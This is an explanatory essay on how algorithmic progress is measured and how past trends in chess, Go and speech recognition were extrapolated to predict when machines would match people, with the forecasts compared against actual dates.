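The best-known figure from this field describes a single problem. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) wrote that in many areas algorithms had improved performance far more than processors had. Its example, which came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning problem that became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. PCAST attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms. Grace calculated from Grötschel's numbers that algorithms had made the problem 2 times faster to solve each year until 1997 and 2.1 times faster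 each year after that, which compounds to about 44,000. She thought he had very likely chosen the problem because its speedup was large.

### Algorithms chosen from textbooks

Thompson and Sherry (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that progress on linear solvers, the kind of program in PCAST's example, might be a poor guide to progress on other algorithms. They collected a broader sample of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks. A family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. For each new method, they calculated how the number of steps grew with the size of the problem, then compared the improvement with gains on a standard measure of processor performance.

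| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously, mostly because a new method made a previously infeasible calculation practical. PCAST's claim therefore holds for some algorithms but not for most.

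The results depend on problem size because a better method often changes how fast the work grows as problems get larger. If one method checks all n items and another needs only about log₂ n steps, the second is about 15 times as fast for 100 items and almost 4 million times as fast for 100 million. The same invention therefore helps much more on a large computer that handles large problems than on a small computer that handles small ones.

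The sample has less of the bias towards fast progress that worried Grace, but it provides little direct evidence about AI. Thompson and Sherry included only methods that guarantee the best answer, which excludes chess programs, image classifiers and most other systems whose scores AI forecasters have projected.

### The computation needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, applied the fixed-result method to neural networks. Their fixed result was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 error of 20.9%. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in the training set and by the number of passes through the set (epochs) the network needed to reach that accuracy.

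By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. According to OpenAI's table, the computation required fell from 3.1 to 0.069 teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a trillion operations a second for a day.

GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as much computation per epoch, so its total computation was 4.3 times lower. EfficientNet, the 2019 network, needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half as much computation per epoch.

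The figure of 44 is sensitive to details of the training. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much the newer networks change at each training step, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

They believed that 44 was more likely to underestimate than overestimate algorithmic progress in image classification. The count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more computation to reach the same accuracy, if they could have reached it at all. Other tasks also improved faster over shorter periods. In translation from English to French, a 2017 network matched the BLEU score of a 2014 system with 61 times less computation.

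*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a later analysis of ImageNet by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who estimated that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, that range implies a gain of anywhere from 10-fold to two-million-fold. It includes both the estimate of 16 months and a rate about equal to Moore's law.

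### Whether the split is well defined

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the "effective" computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the roughly 300,000-fold growth in computation by the 25-fold improvement in algorithms' efficiency. The estimate, which they called speculative, assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation on a small machine as on a large one.

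SAT solvers provide a direct test of whether the two contributions are separate. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old and three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The average numbers solved were:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
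| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, since the new solvers on the old computer beat the old solvers on the new one. But hardware's share of the improvement depends on which change is counted first. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, while together they added 138. Hardware gets credit for 27 of the 138 (20%) if the computer changes first, and for the other 97 (70%) if the solvers, with their 41, change first.

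Part of this gap could come from counting solved problems, because the number solved within a time limit doesn't rise in proportion to speed. But that can't explain why the solvers ranked differently on the two computers. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195). On the old one it solved 77, the fewest of the three new solvers and only slightly more than the 73 solved by Grasp, a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

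Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same problem for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To measure the adaptation, he proposed two matches. The first would measure how little computation the new program needed to beat the old program running on its original hardware. The second would measure how much computation the old program needed to catch up with the new program running on modern hardware. If, for example, the new program could win with 1% of the old program's computation, but the old program needed 10,000 times the new program's computation to catch up, much of the progress would be adaptation.

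Hippke ran a modern program at 1990s levels of computation in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he tested old programs at modern levels. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 of the computation, though this was measured over only ten games. The two ratios are close, so there is little sign of adaptation to newer hardware over these eight years.

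The result is different over a longer period. Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a 2020 one. Hippke ran both programs on modern hardware in a 1,911-game match. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 points behind. Giving Rebel about 200 times more computation therefore closed only 274 points of the 1,215-point gap, or 23%.

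The newer program seems to benefit much more from extra computation. Rebel's 274 points amount to about 36 per doubling. Stockfish 13 fell to Rebel's level only when it examined about 20,000 positions a move instead of 17.5 million. It lost roughly 941 points over those nearly ten halvings, or about 96 per halving. The comparison is rough, because the Stockfish range includes lower levels of computation, where each doubling adds more points. But it suggests that the order of the upgrades matters in chess as well, and that hardware would account for a larger share of the gain if the software changed first.

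Hippke estimated hardware's share of the gain at about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25, and concluded that no fixed percentage was a good answer. The share credited to algorithms may also include some hardware progress, because Stockfish has by default used a neural network to help evaluate positions since version 12, and training that network takes a lot of computation. Christiano had asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that required more computation than the old program's developers could have afforded, or at least to measure its effect.

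Recent work on language models has found a much larger effect of scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the changes they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. The total was still below 100 times when they added other studies' estimates for changes they couldn't test.

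They argued that most of the missing gain appears only on large machines. They compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of a notable model in 2023, gives a saving of several hundred times. Together with a better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text, this saving accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. In total, they reconstructed a gain of 3,360 times. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the gain could be as small as 20 times, less than the 32 times they attributed to a decade of Moore's law.

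The two studies disagree about whether algorithms changed how performance grows with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for such a change in some of its statistical fits and found the effect negligible. That evidence is weak because published models became larger and newer at the same time, so the effects of size and date are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues could separate them by experiment, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated algorithmic progress from scores on many tests, had too little data to examine the effect of scale.

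If scale matters this much, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of an improved Transformer that always needs half the computation of an ordinary one. Its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant, but its advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

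A fixed-result series can therefore rise quickly without showing how much current systems gain from new ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. They noted that a fuller account would allow for scale, and that algorithmic progress had historically depended on continued growth in computation. On that view, a forecaster who expects hardware spending to level off should not assume that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate.

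## Chess and Go rating trends and the dates they predicted

A forecaster who only wants a date can plot the rating of the best chess program each year, on whatever computer it used, and extend the line. This assumes that hardware and software together will keep adding about as many points a year as before. The forecast doesn't require separating their effects, as self-play experiments do by keeping the program fixed and same-machine tests do by keeping the computer fixed.

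### Chess ratings over time

In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) traced computer chess from 800 Elo points, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year. According to Grace, L. Stephen Coles calculated in 1994 that ratings had risen by roughly 40 points a year since 1960. The top rating on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rose by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. A program 800 points below the champion would be predicted to catch up in 20 years at 40 points a year, or in 16 years at 50.

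The early ratings are little better than guesses. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), could not find sources for Moravec's numbers or for Coles's chart, which puts a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950, about seven years before the first complete chess program. Later research machines rarely played people. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counted only a few hundred games between leading programs and people under standard tournament conditions over 40 years, and at most a dozen for any one version of a machine.

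The Swedish list has far more data because its testers play programs against each other on ordinary computers. The February 2019 list covers 148,673 games (SSDF, 2019). It measures differences between programs well, but its connection to human ratings depends on several hundred games that programs played against people.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five fields, including chess and Go. As the title suggests, ratings can rise in a straight line while the computation behind them grows exponentially. A forecaster who extends the line is therefore also assuming that computers will keep getting exponentially faster.

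### How a list produces false jumps

Home computers improved a little every few months, but SSDF's testers replaced theirs only every few years. SSDF's (2019) log of its equipment lists six levels of hardware, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core Ryzen. Each replacement added several years of hardware progress to the ratings at once, and between replacements the list recorded mainly software progress:

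| Years | Main test computer | Top rating, first to last year | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 |
| 2008–2016 | Core 2 Quad, 2.4 GHz | 3,238 to 3,366 | 16 |
| 2017–2021 | Ryzen 7, 3.6 GHz | 3,406 to 3,578 | 43 |

The top rating rose by 971 points between 2000 and 2021, and 445 of those points came in the three years when the leading program moved to a new computer. Some of the 445 points came from new software, so the hardware's effect was smaller. But a line fitted to 2001–2007 alone would have had a slope of 38 points per year, and a line fitted to data ending in 2008 would have had a slope of 76.

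The biggest jump came in 2008, when the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2,935 to 3,238. The testers had switched to new computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, but a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead that year. Grace found large jumps on two other lists whose testers had not changed their hardware, so the new computers explain only part of the Swedish jump. Subtracting their 120 points leaves a gain of 183. A normal year would have brought about 50, so the new software added a little under three extra years of progress.

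AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the same series for discontinuities, meaning jumps above the earlier trend, measured in years of normal progress. It found none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The 2008 jump equaled four years of progress, and AI Impacts attributed it partly to the new hardware.

Changes in method can move every rating without any change in the programs. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, SSDF lowered all its ratings by 100 points in August 2000. Another list, CCRL, later did the same. In CRoberson's thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, Graham Banks of CCRL explained that its ratings had been too high compared with other lists. A chart that joined old and new ratings would show a drop equal to two years' progress. But the usual table of SSDF's year-end leaders shows a rise from 2,594 to 2,607 during 2000. Either someone had restated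 the earlier years or stronger programs had made up the loss.

Subtracting a constant from every rating also can't correct a list whose ratings are spread too far apart. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list rated the best programs too high and the weakest too low because they all relied on the same strengths, such as short-range tactics. A slightly better program would then beat its rivals more reliably than it would beat people. If he was right, the gain of 50 points a year overstated progress against human players, and a forecast of human parity based on that rate would be too early.

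### The predicted dates for chess

In 1957, Herbert Simon forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, but he did not base this on a rating trend. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within a decade, and he won the bet in 1978. As late as 1984, experts on a panel were still divided over whether the best human player would ever lose to a machine, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

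In 1986 Levy extended a line through the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and found that it reached world-champion level in 1994. In a newsgroup thread, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), Jay Whitley described this forecast from Levy and Monty Newborn's 1991 book, *How Computers Play Chess*. The book also reported a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. Their mean answer was 2005, and the median was about 2000 by Whitley's reading.

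The mean left out people who answered "never", such as David Cahlander, so it made the group look more optimistic than it was. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that became Deep Blue, said 1994, and the chess player and programmer Larry Kaufman said 1995. Levy said 2014, which was 20 years later than his own graph had indicated.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the poll but moved his estimate to 2010–2020 in the 1993 thread. He had spent years working on isolated passed pawns, which have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns able to stop them. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough ahead to determine this, and general rules about pawns gave it wrong evaluations. He expected Kasparov to survive the tactics and exploit such gaps. He was right about the weakness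 but underestimated how far deeper search could make up for it.

Hyatt was taking one side of an older dispute among programmers. A 1990 paper by Hans Berliner and colleagues, the developers of Hitech, concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time" (quoted by Regan). That same year, Hsu's group projected a rating of 3,400 for a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies. On Moravec's chart, Deep Blue searched 13 plies but was rated only 2,700 to 2,750, well below the line through earlier machines. Hsu's projected rating was therefore much too high, although Deep Blue was strong enough to beat the world champion.

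The inventor Ray Kurzweil also started from computing speed. He estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level program had to look, then used the speed of special-purpose machines to calculate that one would win the championship in 1998. He later told an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that this was one year too late. He had published the prediction in a book before the event, but the symposium account gives no range of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy was luck.

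Some participants bet money on their forecasts. Steven Edwards wrote in the 1993 thread that he had won $50 on a 1985 bet that a program would reach a US rating of 2,400 by the end of 1990. He then bet his winnings that a program would reach world-champion level by the end of 1995, but none did.

### The 1997 match and the 2006 rating

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov kept his title because the match was not for the championship.

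Six games are weak evidence of which player was stronger. Deep Blue's score of 58% corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, but the 95% range runs from about 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued that Simon's prediction had still not come true, because Deep Blue's team had prepared it specifically for Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for a championship. Levy (1997), reviewing two decades of predictions in the *ICGA Journal*, rated Deep Blue more highly, placing it among the world's top four players alongside Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. He also compared people's guesses with extrapolations from positions examined per second and from the yearly gain in strength.

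Regan tried to get more information from the few games by rating each move against the choices of a strong later program. His method rated Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2,850, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov's at 2,585, give or take 260. Deep Blue's rating was slightly higher in 1996, at 2,915, when it lost. Kasparov's low figures may partly reflect the positions he faced, and moves rate higher when they are similar to the later program's choices. Still, the estimates give no sign that Deep Blue improved greatly between the two matches.

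IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, and results from other programs put the crossover later. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two programs in 2003. In 2005 the special-purpose machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2,851.

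Those two numbers come from different pools of players, so the comparison depends on how SSDF tied its scale to human ratings. If it had never taken off the 100 points in 2000, its top program would have passed 2,851 by the end of 2002. The date of parity could therefore be 1997, 2002 or 2006, and the ranking of the forecasts changes with it:

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted | Compared with 1997 | Compared with 2006 |
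|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | judgement | by 1967 | 30 years early | 39 years early |
| Levy, 1986 | line through ratings | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1980s | machine speed | 1998 | 1 year late | 8 years early |
| Hsu, 1989 | answer to poll | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Poll median, 1989 | 43 answers | about 2000 | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| Poll mean, 1989 | answers with a date | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
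| Levy, 1989 | answer to poll | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |
| Hyatt, 1993 | judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late | 4–14 years late |

Respondents to the Edmonton poll predicted when a program would "defeat the human World Champion", and people in the 1993 thread disagreed about whether that meant winning a game or a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997. Hyatt, who had taken part in the poll, remembered the question as being about a match. If he was right, the 1997 column is the one to use, and the two trend forecasts did well. But the poll median did as well as Levy's line, so chess is only weak evidence that extrapolation beat expert judgement.

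The 2006 date suits a forecast about ordinary computers. At the end of 1990, the top program on the Swedish list was rated 2,138. Its rating would pass 2,851 in 2005 if it gained 50 points a year, or in 2002 if it gained 62, the average over the previous five years. A forecaster who used this list to predict a match against IBM's machine would have been five to eight years late, because Deep Blue ran on special chips that no home user had.

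### The trend in Go

Go programs started much further behind. Players rise from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then through the amateur dan grades, with each amateur grade worth roughly one handicap stone. Professional grades are closer together, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats them as a third of a stone apart and places a top professional (9 dan) level with an amateur 9 dan.

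Grace's estimate of one stone a year comes from several incomplete records. Until 2000, the Ing Cup offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a set handicap. The winning handicap fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. The evidence for the 1980s is mostly informed guesses, including those of the programmer David Fotland, who warned that the data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. On an internet Go server, the program Zen19 was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, and 5 dan by early 2012, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*.

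The steady average combines a slow period and a fast one. Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, wrote that programs progressed "at a snail's pace" until 2006, when they were about as strong as an average amateur. Extra computing power had done little to improve them. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, the simulated-game method that MoGo and Pachi used, and for the first time faster hardware reliably made Go programs stronger.

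Extending the trend at one stone a year gives different dates from different starting points:

| Starting point | Approximate strength | Stones short of 9 dan | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handtalk, end of 1997 | 6 kyu | 14 | end of 2011 |
| Zen19, early 2012 | 5 dan | 4 | early 2016 |
| Crazy Stone, early 2014 | 5½ dan | 3½ | late 2017 |

The first estimate uses matches in which Handtalk, with an 11-stone handicap, beat two of three Taiwanese trainee professionals. The last uses Crazy Stone's win over the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, which The Escapist reported in 2014. Another program had already beaten a top professional with the same handicap in 2012, so progress measured by handicaps had almost stopped. A forecaster in 2014 therefore had some reason to add a few years to the predicted date.

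### What people expected of Go

Wei recalled in *Notch one more for computers* that a *New York Times* article, published two months after Deep Blue's victory, said a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. This was a judgement about the game's difficulty, not based on a performance trend.

A rough estimate based on hardware also gave a date that was far too late. In August 2008 the program MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. One of its programmers said that doubling the program's computing power let it win 63% of games against the original. *How long until a computer beats a pro*, by Hearn, treated this as a gain of half a stone, so gaining one stone required four times the computing power, which would take about four years. Kim thought MoGo would find it hard to win with eight stones. At four years per stone, closing an eight-stone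 gap would take 32 years, until 2040.

Hearn recognised that the hardware calculation ignored better software, which he thought might save a decade. Ten years seemed more reasonable to him intuitively, and that proved much closer. The combined trend of one stone a year, starting from the same match, would have given about 2016. The hardware estimate implied only a quarter of a stone a year, so it left out most of the progress in the longer record.

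One bet shows how quickly Go programs were improving. John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player, bet 1,000 dollars that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won 4–0 against Many Faces of Go in 2010. In January 2012, about a year after the deadline, he lost a rematch 3–1 to Zen19, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reported.

In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought a program might be ten years away from beating a top professional. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted 2015. A 2016 survey of AI researchers also asked about Go, but specified that the program could learn from no more games than a person plays.

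Signs of faster progress appeared before AlphaGo. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a neural network that had learned from professional games. It beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The wiki also lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that month saying neural networks looked set to beat the best human players.

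### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo by combining neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore dated superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs had passed beginner level.

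AlphaGo was close to the trend when measured by dates. It beat Lee Sedol in the year that Zen19's record implied and about a year and a half before the date implied by Crazy Stone's. But beating a champion establishes only a program's minimum strength, so AlphaGo may have been several stones above the trend line even though the match took place close to the predicted dates.

Results against other programs suggest a larger jump. On a single computer, AlphaGo lost only one of 500 games to other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 Elo points. At Hearn's conversion of about 185 points per stone, AlphaGo was almost six stones ahead, or six years of normal progress. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single loss, some opponents were well below the best programs, and games between programs can exaggerate differences in strength. srconstantin (2017), in *performance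 trends in ai*, likewise found that chess had improved along a roughly straight line while AlphaGo was notably stronger than earlier Go programs.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as evidence that AI abilities can rise abruptly. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained only a little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". On this view, a system's abilities can improve abruptly even if its components improve gradually.

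Critics reply that the earlier trend was based on programs built by small teams and run on modest computers. In November 2014, leading programs competed on two-core laptops at one event, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match against Fan Hui. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on many rival programs. Extra hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a professional. Neural networks were also quickly improving rival programs. Facebook's Darkforest rose by two or three grades within a few months.

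The cluster explains only part of AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo on many computers beat AlphaGo on one computer in 77% of games, an advantage of about 210 rating points, but the single-computer version also beat its rivals almost every time. That computer was itself powerful, however, and nobody ran Zen or Crazy Stone on equal equipment with a comparable team. The share of the jump that came from better ideas alone is therefore unmeasured.

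Go programs on home computers offer a partial check on the late-2017 date from Crazy Stone's record. Pascutto wrote that, within 12 years of the 2006 breakthrough, anyone with a personal computer could potentially have a professional-level opponent through free programs such as his own Leela Zero. That puts professional strength on ordinary hardware at around 2018. But Leela Zero reproduced methods that DeepMind had published, so it might have arrived later if Google had never funded AlphaGo.

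## Speech recognition error rates and their extrapolation

Speech researchers kept replacing the test on which they measured error rates, so a forecaster had several short trends to work with, each for a different kind of speech. An error rate also can't fall below zero. Chess and Go ratings, by contrast, have no fixed ceiling, and programs built decades apart can share one scale.

### The NIST evaluations

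From the late 1980s, NIST ran regular public tests of speech recognition, many of them on recordings paid for by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how the tasks became harder over time. In Resource Management, an early task, people read aloud queries to a naval database, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later tasks used newspaper articles read aloud, then news broadcasts, then telephone conversations. A chart in NIST's *Speech to Text* plots error rates on the tasks from 1988 to 2003 on a logarithmic scale. The error rate on a task typically fell quickly and then flattened, and researchers moved on to a harder one.

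On the Resource Management benchmark, the lowest error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, a decline of about 35% a year. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell by 17% in a year, from 16.2% to 13.5%.

Error rates rose again when researchers moved to harder tasks. One of the best recognisers for newspaper sentences had an error rate of about 67% when researchers tried it on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on set topics. In the summer of 1996, according to *Learning string edit distance*, the same technology had an error rate below 5% on read speech and above 45% on Switchboard. A forecaster who extended the Resource Management trend in 1991 would have expected an error rate below 1% by about 1994. Even if correct, that forecast would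 have been a poor guide to error rates on telephone calls.

### How far machines were behind people

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best published machine result on each of several tasks with the best human result on the same or similar material:

| Task | Machine error | Human error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 |
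| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% | 3 |
| Resource Management | 3.6% | 0.1% | 36 |
| Business news, good microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% | 17 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 24% | 0.8% | 30 |
| Switchboard conversations | 43% | 4% | 11 |

Lippmann concluded that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. Later writers shortened this to "ten times", but the ratio ranged from 3 to 80 and depended on how the experimenters measured human performance. For business news, Lippmann used the majority answer of three listeners, which had an average error rate of 0.5%. Individual listeners averaged 1.9%, so combining their answers made the human lead almost four times as large. For machines, he used the best system's score on each task, although no single system could have achieved all those scores.

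Lippmann also described an experiment on why machines had such trouble recognizing conversational speech. People held telephone conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Since the words were the same, the casual way people spoke accounted for almost half the errors on the conversations.

### A tenfold fall every decade

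Church (2004), in *Speech and Language Processing*, wrote that speech recognition error rates were falling tenfold per decade, and offered this as an example of consistent progress. That rate is a fall of 21% a year, or a halving about every three years. Error rates had fallen faster on the Resource Management task and slightly more slowly on broadcast news.

Error rates on Switchboard fell much more slowly. At Church's rate, they would have dropped from 43% in 1995 to 5.4% in 2004 and 4.3% in 2005. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the winning error rate in the 2004 evaluation as 15.2%, nearly three times the projected figure, though that evaluation used different calls. The best published result on Switchboard was 4.3% by 2022, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), so the tenfold fall took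 about a quarter of a century. Church had warned that fields do not always move in a consistent direction, and that fundamental changes sometimes invalidate the assumptions behind a trend.

### Moore's extrapolation from training hours

Church's trend ran over calendar time, whereas Moore's 2003 forecast ran over hours of training speech. Moore, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used results that Lori Lamel and colleagues had published in 2000 and 2002. Their systems transcribed broadcast news after training on anything from about ten minutes to 140 hours of speech. When Moore plotted the error rate against the logarithm of the training hours, the points lay close to a straight line:

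Word error rate = a − b × log₁₀(hours)

Here a is the error rate after one hour of training, and b is the number of percentage points by which the error rate falls each time the hours increase tenfold. In one series from 2000, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140 hours. That is 5.4 points for a 17.5-fold increase, so b is about 4.3. Removing the remaining 21 points would take 4.8 more tenfold increases, for a total of just under 10 million hours. Moore estimated 3 to 10 million hours from the 2000 results and 600,000 to 800,000 from the 2002 results.

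He compared these figures with the amount of speech people hear. By his rough estimates, a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. By his extrapolation, a machine trained on 10,000 hours would still have an error rate of 10% to 20%, although ten-year-olds recognise speech well. Reducing the error rate to zero would take between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening.

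Moore used the lines to argue that collecting more speech was not a satisfactory route to human performance, and that researchers needed methods that would change the slope. He did not expect anyone to collect enough speech to reach the end of the lines. He had made the same argument two years earlier in *There's No Data Like More Data*, with only the 2000 results. There he found it reassuring that his two extended lines stayed parallel over four orders of magnitude. Two straight lines with the same slope stay parallel however far anyone extends them, so this added nothing to the evidence from the measured range.

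The range of answers also depends heavily on which points the line passes through. The following calculation is not Moore's, but it uses his table. In the "supervised" series of 2002, for which people had transcribed the training speech, the error rate was 53.1% with 0.2 hours, 33.3% with 1 hour, 20.7% with 33, 19.1% with 67 and 18.0% with 123. Different choices of points give these results:

| Points used | Fall per tenfold increase in hours | Hours needed for zero errors |
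|---|---|---|
| First and last of the five | 12.6 points | about 3,300 |
| Last three | 4.7 points | about 800,000 |
| Last two | 4.2 points | about 2.6 million |

The row for the last three points uses a line from the 33-hour point to the 123-hour point. A least-squares line through all three gives about 750,000 hours. Moore's estimate of 600,000 to 800,000 hours is consistent with the later points but not with the whole series, which curves because each tenfold increase in hours removed fewer errors than the one before.

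If the bend continued, the error rate might never reach zero. As with the ImageNet errors, a curve in which the error rate falls by a constant proportion fits the last three points at least as well as the straight line. At 800,000 hours, where the straight line reaches zero, the curve still predicts an error rate of about 7%.

### The plateau reported around 2010

By 2010 some observers thought progress had stopped. In his widely read essay *Rest in Peas* (2010), Robert Fortner used NIST's chart to argue that accuracy on conversation had levelled off at 80% in 2001, compared with as much as 98% for people. He wrote that extra data and computing power had made no difference since. According to Grace, Moore thought in 2012 that error rates on conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. She also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who considered a plateau well below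 human level normal for language and vision software.

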